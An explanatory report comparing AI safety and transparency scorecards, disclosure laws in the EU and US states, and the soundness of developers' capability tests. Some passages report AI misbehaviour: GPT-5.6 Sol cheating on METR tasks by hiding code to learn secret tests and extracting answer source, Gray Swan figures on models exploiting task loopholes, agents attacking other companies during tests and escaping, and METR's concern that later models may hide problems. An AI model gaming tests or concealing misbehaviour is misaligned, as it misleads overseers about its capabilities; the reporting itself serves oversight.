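The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected the evidence. It also sent the companies 35 questions, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about. The overall score, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, is the average for the six areas. These are the results from July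 2026, with three of the areas:

| Developer | Overall | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B− | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B− | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D | F | C− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D− | F |
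| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D− | F | F |

Every company's grade for information sharing was at least as high as its overall grade, but six of the nine failed on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable systems. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which shows that a grade in one is a poor guide to the grade in the other.

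The experts could mark a company down for its conduct, which a disclosure index doesn't do. Meta's whistleblowing policy got reasonable marks, but the experts lowered the company's grade because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases. xAI failed on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors.

The grades are harder to check because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. They did disagree about how to treat missing evidence. On whistleblowing at some of the lower-ranked companies, some experts found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

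A few indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute or agreeing with a policy. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets people download and modify its models, so the objection is fair for some indicators. One of these covers preventing users from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral has published neither.

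### Openness

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched the European Open Source AI Index, which they run from Radboud University in the Netherlands. They score models on 15 features in three groups: availability, documentation and access. They treat openness as a matter of degree because companies often call a model "open source" when they have released little more than its weights.

The features defined on the European Open Source AI Index website include the weights, the training code, the sources of the training data, a peer-reviewed paper and the licence. Several overlap with questions in the Stanford index, such as those on data and hardware. But the European index gives developers no credit for their rules for users, risk tests or monitoring after release.

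Experts have not yet agreed on what "open source" means for AI. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says that measuring each component of a model separately, as the Radboud team does, is probably better than using a single definition.

On 27 August 2026 the list had 123 text models. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, came first, and Apertus, from a Swiss research initiative, came second. BLOOMZ came third. Its makers and their allies had complained that the Stanford index undervalued it in 2023, and this ranking supports them, at least if transparency means releasing materials. Most of the best-known models from large companies were in the lower half.

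A company's position varies a lot from model to model. Meta's Llama 4 was 86th, but its small MobileLLM was 17th. OpenAI's open model, GPT OSS, was 61st. The list doesn't include OpenAI's flagship models or any model by Anthropic. The positions are also less exact than they look. The list has long runs in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that many models are tied.

### The ranks side by side

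The table shows each company's rank, with the number of companies or models in brackets. For documents scored by language models, it marks only the companies named as reaching 80%, because the scores are too rough for a full ranking to add much. For openness, it uses a well-known text model from each company. A dash elsewhere means the scorecard has no entry for the company.

| Developer | Stanford transparency index (13) | Documents scored by language models | White House promises (16) | Safety practice (9) | Openness (123) |
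|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | – | 7 | – | 71 (Granite) |
| Anthropic | 4 | 80% | 2 | 1 | – |
| Google | 5 | – | 3 | 3 | 83 (Gemma) |
| Amazon | 6 | – | 5= | – | – |
| OpenAI | 7 | – | 1 | 2 | 61 (GPT OSS) |
| DeepSeek | 8 | – | – | 8 | 66 (R1) |
| Meta | 9 | 80% | 5= | 4 | 86 (Llama 4) |
| Alibaba | 10 | – | – | 6 | 118 (Qwen) |
| Mistral | 11 | – | – | 9 | 96 (Mistral Large 3) |
| xAI | 12= | 80% | – | 7 | 122 (Grok 2) |
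| Microsoft | – | 80% | 4 | – | 47 (Phi) |

The Stanford index and the safety grades put their eight shared developers in a similar order. The rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Anthropic ranks first of the eight on both, and Google and OpenAI take the next two places.

This does not prove that transparent companies are safer, because the experts relied mainly on what companies had published. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A secretive company would probably get low marks from both teams even if its precautions were excellent.

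Six developers appear in both the Stanford index and the White House study, and the correlation between their results in the two is slightly negative, at about −0.3. Among these six, IBM ranks first in the Stanford index and last in the White House study, while OpenAI ranks fifth in the index and first in the study.

Different scorers don't explain this reversal, because Klyman and Bommasani worked on both projects and used a similar method. Timing doesn't explain it either, because IBM already had the highest score of the six on the transparency index in May 2024, seven months before the White House study's evidence cutoff.

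The rankings differ because the two scorecards use different questions. IBM got full marks from the Stanford team on data, computing power and other inputs to its model, but none of the White House commitments concerns those subjects. The commitments include testing by outsiders, sharing information with governments and protecting weights, areas where OpenAI did better than IBM. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators for the commitments but earned hardly any of the Stanford team's points on inputs.

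xAI's results differ even more. Mamirov and colleagues observe that its documents for Grok 4.1 concentrate on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, and topics like these carry much of the weight in their scoring. The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel judged the content of xAI's risk assessment, and one found "gaping holes", including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research. A developer can cover a topic and still test it badly. The Stanford team also scored an older model, Grok 3, and asked much more about how xAI had built it.

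Among the eight developers in both indices, DeepSeek ranks fourth for disclosure and seventh for safety. It published technical details of R1 and released the weights, which helped its score in the Stanford index and on openness. But it hasn't published a safety framework and didn't answer the institute's survey.

Mistral's three ranks are for two different models and the company itself. The Stanford team scored Medium 3, a closed model, while the Radboud team scored Mistral Large 3, which anyone can download. The safety experts graded the company. Mistral did fairly badly all three times, but the score for Medium 3 isn't relevant to somebody who wants to download a model.

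### Which scorecard to use

A photographer who wants to know what a company has disclosed about its training data should check the scores for individual questions in the Stanford index. A law firm that wants to run a model on its own computers to keep clients' contracts in-house should start with the openness index, but the firm will have to test the model's safety itself or find someone who has.

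An investor who wants to know whether a company takes reasonable precautions will learn most from the safety grades, especially the experts' written reasons, which show whether a low grade comes from bad conduct or missing evidence. The White House study is the best of these sources for a legislator deciding whether to rely on voluntary promises, though after two years it is better evidence about how governments should write such promises than about how the companies behave now.

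The automated scores are most useful for finding documents. A journalist writing about a new release could use them to see quickly which subjects the developer seems to have covered, and then read the documents.

None of the five scorecards shows how a particular model will behave in a customer's product, which takes testing to find out. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the safety company Gray Swan has tested whether models cheat by exploiting loopholes in a task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, best resisted malicious instructions hidden in material it read, so even a good score for Google as a company would be a poor guide to which of its models to buy.

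## What do disclosure laws require that an index cannot?

Unlike the Stanford index, a disclosure law can force a company to answer, punish it for a false answer, and give officials information that the public never sees. Midjourney, for example, scored zero on the index's questions about how it built its model and faced no penalty. EU law now requires it to publish a summary of its training data. California's and New York's laws require less disclosure about data and more about catastrophic risks.

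### Who sees what under the EU AI Act

According to the Commission, as quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Act requires developers to document certain facts for authorities or for "downstream providers", the businesses that build products on a model. The only document about the model that every developer must publish is the summary of training content.

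The EU code of practice includes a documentation form that marks who may see each item. These are the main ones:

| Information | Authorities, on request | Businesses that build on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licence and permitted uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the developer trained the model, and why it chose that way | Yes | No | No |
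| Computing power and energy used in training | Yes | No | No |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes | Yes | In summary |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand the computing figures that Google withholds from the public, but it has to keep them confidential. A law firm has a right to some of the documentation if it builds its own contract-reading tool on Google's model, but not if it buys a finished tool.

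Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of this paperwork unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Exempt developers must still publish the training summary.

### The public summary beside the index

The form for the summary comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers much of the same ground as the index's upstream questions, though usually in less detail:

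| Subject | EU summary | Stanford index |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | One of three ranges for each kind of data | A figure for each kind, to one significant digit |
| Public datasets | Name and link for every "large" dataset | The five largest |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what kinds | The five largest sources, and how the developer paid for them |
| Crawled websites | Crawler's name and behaviour, dates, top 10% of domain names | Crawler's name and how to opt out |
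| Synthetic data | Models that produced it | The five largest sources |
| Data made by people | A general description | Sources, instructions to workers, pay and protections |
| Languages | A general description | The share of each |
| Processing | Respect for opt-outs, removal of illegal content | All methods, their purposes and how they work |
| Access for outsiders, replication | Nothing | One question on each |

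The EU form requires more detail about websites, because many publishers could use a list of domain names to check whether a developer had copied their material. It requires very little detail about dataset size. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. IBM trained its small Granite model on 12 trillion tokens, which is above that range, so it would tick the same box as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

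The Commission kept the ranges wide to protect trade secrets. It also requires only limited information on licensed data, because the rightsholders already know what they signed. Developers must name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge. These limits protect the companies, but the form reveals least about the sources that are hardest for outsiders to discover in other ways.

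### What OpenAI's summary leaves out

OpenAI's summary for Astra names one dataset and describes websites only in broad categories, which is far less detail than the official form requires.

A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of the public data of its kind. OpenAI ticked text, images, video and audio under public datasets, but the only large dataset it listed was text from Common Crawl. If no public image dataset exceeded 3%, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, since 33 could supply at most 99% of the public images. The same calculation applies to video and audio. OpenAI may have used that many small datasets of each kind, but it seems likelier that the list is incomplete. The list says only that the training data "includes" text from Common Crawl.

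Even that entry is hard to use. Common Crawl comes in dated versions, and most companies don't say which ones they used, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which grades these summaries. Without the version, a newspaper can't look up whether its pages were included.

OpenAI answered the question about licensing deals by ticking an "other" box that isn't on the official form, so OpenAI must have added it. The company explained that its partnerships may include access to archives and metadata, which doesn't answer the question.

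On its form, the Commission asks for a list of domain names, gives "example.com" as the format, and suggests attaching a file. But in its explanatory notice it asks for the domains in "summarised narrative form", which sounds like OpenAI's categories, so OpenAI has a better excuse for leaving out the names. The AI Accountability Lab had found by August that no developer listed the websites it crawled.

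A full list still wouldn't help every rightsholder. Developers rank the domains by how much they took from each, so a photographer's small website would probably fall outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used an unlisted site, but doesn't require it.

OpenAI answered "no" when asked if it had trained Astra on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" for its other services, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, so the first answer is misleading on its own. On illegal content, OpenAI says that its measures "may include" automated filters and keyword rules, so readers can't tell which ones it applied.

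According to the summary, OpenAI collected some of the data as late as August 2026, less than a month before release. It also paid professionals to produce examples of office work and used unnamed models from other companies to generate training data. Astra's system card includes very little of this.

### Who has complied?

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers of models already on the EU market by then, including the flagship models in the 2025 index, have until 2 August 2027. The digital-policy group Open Future warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that companies might present new models as updates of old ones to use the later deadline. OpenAI hasn't done this with Astra, which it describes as a new model.

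For the first year the AI Office had no power to enforce the rules, and the largest developers mostly ignored the requirement to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They did find four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled one. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and should have published its summary by then, but the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began.

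The threat of fines seems to have worked, at least on the number of documents. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December, when its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also listed 46 models that apparently needed a summary and had none. Here are some of its grades:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
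| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | C+ | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney's models | D | D+ |

Transparency here means clear and complete information, and usefulness means that people can find the document and act on it. The grades come from up to 242 small checks, which are stricter than the law because the researchers count optional parts of the form as mandatory. A grade of C therefore doesn't prove a violation. One researcher did the scoring for the original study and another checked it, which is a weaker safeguard than two independent scorers.

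IBM and Writer came first and second in the 2025 index, but the researchers couldn't find summaries for IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2 or Writer's Palmyra X5 and X6. They call their list of missing summaries preliminary and say that summaries are very hard to find, so the documents may exist. Still, a company can evidently answer 34 upstream questions for Stanford without publishing the legally required summary where the researchers could find it.

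Midjourney, by contrast, disclosed almost nothing about its training data until the law required a summary, and its summary is among the worst in the table. Getting a useful summary from a reluctant company takes enforcement as well as a legal requirement.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and restrict a model's sale in the EU. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

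The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data because they had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks with the office. Others, including some leading developers, received questions about safety, outside testing and monitoring. A company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

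In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their AI agents attacked other companies during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The courts may have to settle this. In early December the AI Accountability Lab still described the work on training summaries as an investigation.

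The office has limited capacity, with only 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. A photographer who suspects copying has to prove it in a national court, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains.

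The photographer can't easily complain about a poor summary either. The AI Office has opened a complaints tool for the public, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Businesses that build on a model have a separate channel for those complaints, and insiders can report violations anonymously. So the people the summary is mainly meant to help have the weakest means of getting it corrected.

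### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model doing something such as helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out an autonomous cyberattack or escaping control.

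Large developers have five main duties under the Act:

| Duty | Who receives the information |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Public |
| Publish a report with each new model, including summaries of risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played | Public |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials |
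| Summarise the catastrophic risks of using models internally, normally every three months | State officials |
| Protect employees who work on these risks from retaliation, and give them an anonymous way to report concerns | The company's management |

The fourth duty covers a company's use of its own models before release, which the index leaves out. But the public doesn't see the summaries it requires, and they cover only assessments of catastrophic risk. A company could use an unreleased model for tasks ranging from coding to hiring without reporting most of that use.

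The third duty is also narrower than it sounds, because a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal hurt nobody, so the company probably would not have had to report it in California.

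Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it. They must also keep the full version for five years. These requirements are better than the stock reasons some companies in the index give for withholding information. But the company makes the initial decision about what to redact, and readers cannot compare the published version with the full one.

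New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is modelled largely on California's law and allows similar redactions, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could check whether a company follows its published framework, which neither an index team nor a reader can do from outside.

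None of these three laws is mainly about training data. California has a separate training data law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes these summaries as high-level.

### What the laws add, and what they miss

The main differences between the laws and the index are these:

| | Stanford index | EU AI Act | California and New York |
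|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 13 that the team selected | All that put a general-purpose model on the EU market | Developers of the largest models |
| If a company refuses | No score, or a score from public sources | Orders and fines | Lawsuits by the state |
| If an answer is false | Nothing, unless someone notices | Fines for misleading the AI Office | Penalties for false statements to the public about catastrophic risk |
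| Maximum penalty | A low score | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Main readers | Public | Officials, businesses, public | Public, officials |
| Breadth | 100 questions, from data to social effects | Training data for the public, more for officials | Catastrophic risk |

California's rule on false statements fills a gap, since a company can earn points on the index for a claim that nobody has checked. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The penalty is small for a large developer, however, since a $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin.

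The American laws reach far fewer companies than the EU's. The computation used to train a language model is commonly estimated as six times its parameters times its training tokens. For IBM's Granite-3-8B this gives about 5.8 × 10²³ operations (6 × 8 billion × 12 trillion), roughly 170 times below the threshold in California's law. The same model is well above 10²³, the rough threshold for a general-purpose model in the Commission's guidelines. IBM therefore told the Stanford team more about Granite than California's law would have required.

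No law listed here requires a company to publish its energy use, the pay of its data workers or statistics on how people use its models, so the public still depends on voluntary disclosure for this information. The laws also don't produce a ranking. The AI Office can find a company's summary inadequate, but it doesn't publish a table comparing summaries, so researchers in Dublin publish one, which shows that Amazon's summary is better than Meta's.

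### The case against more mandates

More disclosure rules would cost money. The EU summary is short, but a company has to trace its data, have lawyers review every sentence, and repeat the work for new models. A large developer also has to meet different requirements in the EU, California and New York, and annual audits will cost more than filling in forms. Lawmakers have tried to spare small companies by setting a revenue threshold in California and letting small firms in the EU list fewer domain names.

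Cost is a weak excuse for the worst summaries, though. The Swiss AI Initiative and Pleias, a small French developer, have some of the best grades on the Dublin list, and both have fewer staff than Microsoft, whose Phi-4 has the lowest grade. Small developers of open models may find the form easier because they have fewer secrets and lawsuits to worry about.

Security is a better argument, since details of safeguards and unfixed flaws can help attackers. Sending these details only to officials reduces this danger, but the public then has to trust that officials read and act on them, which is a lot of work for a 36-person unit. Officials' files can also attract hackers, so even confidential reports should probably leave out the most dangerous details.

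Mandates may also produce disclosures that nobody reads. The Dublin researchers found some summaries only by accident or after following several links, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic and its peers don't take California's AB 2013 seriously, because Anthropic's disclosure looked to him as if its own chatbot had written it. But style is poor evidence of authorship, and a chatbot could write an accurate disclosure.

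A summary can be useful even if few people read it. A photographers' association, for example, could read Astra's and warn its members that OpenAI crawled document-sharing sites. But the summary doesn't name the sites, and this is a bigger problem than low readership because even a diligent reader can't do much without the names.

The laws may encourage this vagueness. Developers already face copyright suits, and the Law Society of Ireland warns that the EU's rules could add to their legal exposure. A company that makes a precise claim about risk may have to defend it against California's attorney general. Phrases like "may include" are safer in both cases, unless regulators start rejecting them. The AI Office could start with the domain names, because its form calls for a list and OpenAI's answer contains none.

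## Is the research behind the disclosures sound?

A high disclosure score doesn't show that a developer's research is sound. A company can describe a badly designed test in full, or publish only a sentence about a careful one. Outsiders often can't judge the research, because only two of the 13 developers in the 2025 index published what others would need to repeat their capability tests.

### What makes research sound?

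A developer's research record consists of the experiments, data, code, failed runs and write-ups behind its published claims. The public usually sees only the write-ups. Someone with access to the whole record could judge it by asking these questions:

| Quality | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Valid measure | Does the test measure what the developer claims? | A coding test rejects programs that work |
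| Fair comparison | Did everyone take the same test under the same conditions? | Human experts get a harder version than the model |
| Stated uncertainty | How far off could the result be? | A developer gives one score with no margin of error |
| Reproducibility | Can outsiders repeat the test? | The developer keeps its prompts private |
| Independent checking | Has anyone without a stake in the result examined it? | Only the company's own staff see the model's answers |
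| Reporting of failures | Does the public learn about bad results and broken tests? | A developer runs a test ten times and publishes the best score |

Research can meet one of these criteria and fail another. If a test's answer key is wrong, for example, anyone can repeat the test and get the same wrong result.

A very detailed report can reveal gaps in the research. IBM scored 95 on the Stanford index but had not measured its train-test overlap or the effect of its safeguards.

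A report can also leave out good research. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI decides in advance which test results would suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. This is good practice because it makes a worrying result harder to explain away. But in its report on o3, OpenAI didn't specify which results would have changed its conclusion.

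### What developers disclose about their tests

Nearly all the developers in the 2025 index published results of capability tests, but only four published results of risk tests. The other nine may still have tested for risks. To earn the point, a developer must run the tests before release and publish the results at the same time as the model, so a company that publishes them months later gets a 0.

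Wan and colleagues ask for the code and prompts used in a test because seemingly minor details can greatly change its result. A model may do better with a different instruction, a web search tool or several attempts at each question. If two companies report 70% and 75% on the same test without giving these details, the difference may come from the testing rather than the models.

Even with published code, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on a closed model after the company has withdrawn the model. An open model can still be tested years later by anyone who has downloaded it.

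No developer earned the point for train-test overlap, so readers can't work out how much of a score could come from memory. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of unfamiliar questions and every question it has seen before. A 4% overlap would raise its score only to 61.6% (4 + 0.6 × 96), but a 20% overlap would raise it to 68% (20 + 0.6 × 80), which could put it ahead of a better model that had never seen the questions.

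Outsiders can rarely calculate the overlap themselves because they don't have the training data. Even developers may underestimate it, since a search for exact copies misses a question that someone has reworded or translated.

### SWE-bench Verified

Memorised answers and faulty tests both turned up in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that companies often cited when they released models. The problems come from real repairs to open-source software. A model receives a description of a fault and the surrounding code, then writes a repair, which hidden tests check. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, which seemed to mean that the model could repair about four fifths of such faults.

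OpenAI created this set in August 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older version and remove the faulty ones. Three engineers examined each problem. In February 2026 the company published a new audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, and stopped reporting scores on the set.

For the audit, OpenAI chose the 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any fault they found. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

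| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are too narrow and reject repairs that work | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description |
| The tests are too wide and check for things nobody asked for | 18.8% | The description covers one fault, and the tests check for three |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. OpenAI didn't audit the 362 problems that o3 usually solved, and some of those may also have faults, such as tests that accept an incorrect fix.

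Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The test for one required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software's makers had added this setting in about version 4.1, which it had presumably learned in training.

To find out whether other companies' models had also seen the problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds per problem. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The published examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. But OpenAI didn't report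 how many problems each model had seen, so readers can't tell how much memorization raised their scores.

Better disclosure would have solved only part of this problem. Readers given a figure for train-test overlap would have known that answers might have been memorised. Public code and prompts would not have fixed the faulty tests, because anyone repeating the evaluation would have used the same tests.

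OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering audit of its own benchmark, though companies had already been quoting scores on it for a year and a half. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to a news summary on NeuronFeed, it has since found serious faults in about 30% of that set's 731 public problems too.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a score (METR, 2026). The same tests had worked well enough for earlier models.

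METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks and estimates its "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that a time horizon of ten hours doesn't mean the model can work for ten hours without a break.

Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

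| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. The interval is wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

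Counting cheating as failure makes sense to a customer who wants working software, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for solving a different problem from the one METR set. Excluding the tasks on which the model cheated may skew the results, because the remaining tasks may not be typical.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. If OpenAI had published only "11.3 hours", it would have correctly reported the result of METR's usual method. Readers would probably have concluded that Sol was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos, without knowing that a different rule gave a result more than 20 times higher. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* makes that comparison from the 11.3-hour figure.

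METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so some of the evidence came from the company under evaluation.

METR's independence also had limits. It worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

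The post states its uncertainty and reports failures well. METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected incidents and told METR about them. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to hide them. The system card with the fewest reported incidents therefore may not describe the safest model.

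### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

Both cases show how much depends on details that a single score leaves out. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out which details developers should report when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups:

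| Group | Criteria | What a developer should report, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, what score would rule it out, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, who wrote the answers, how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
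| Results | 3 | Average or highest score, margin of error, results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | Human experts' scores and how they took the test, or why there are none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, any disagreements among staff |

The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It doesn't fully cover experiments in which people attempt a task with and without AI, or exercises in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model.

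A scorer marks each test in a system card separately but applies the criteria on interpretation once, to the whole card. A developer gets half a point on a criterion for meeting its minimum requirement, and a full point for also meeting all or most of its further requirements. Some criteria don't apply to every test. For instance, the six about human or automated graders don't apply to multiple-choice tests.

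Under the criterion on uncertainty, for example, "The model scored 47%" earns nothing. Adding a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 53% meets the minimum and earns half a point. Also stating that the result comes from ten complete runs of the test earns the full point.

STREAM is stricter than the Stanford index in requiring the information to be in the system card itself. A developer gets no credit for human experts' scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. They also consider a card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

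Some information about weapons is too dangerous to publish. A developer can still earn credit by giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including that body's confirmation in the card. This is better than "not disclosed" because someone outside the company has seen the evidence.

Like the Stanford index, STREAM scores the reporting of research, not its quality. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply even if its tests are "highly flawed". A developer that uses an AI model to grade answers can get full credit without checking the grader's accuracy, as long as it admits this and briefly explains why. It can also get full credit for reporting that its safety team had only two days to consider the results before release. These admissions are useful because they give readers reason to distrust the conclusion, but someone who saw only the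 total score would miss them.

A truthful disclosure can still miss faults in a test. One of STREAM's criteria covers how a test's makers checked its grading. If that criterion had applied to coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI could have truthfully answered that three engineers had reviewed every problem, even though dozens of the problems were faulty.

### How three system cards did

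Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published all three in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed, so the results are probably better than the industry average at the time.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
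|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

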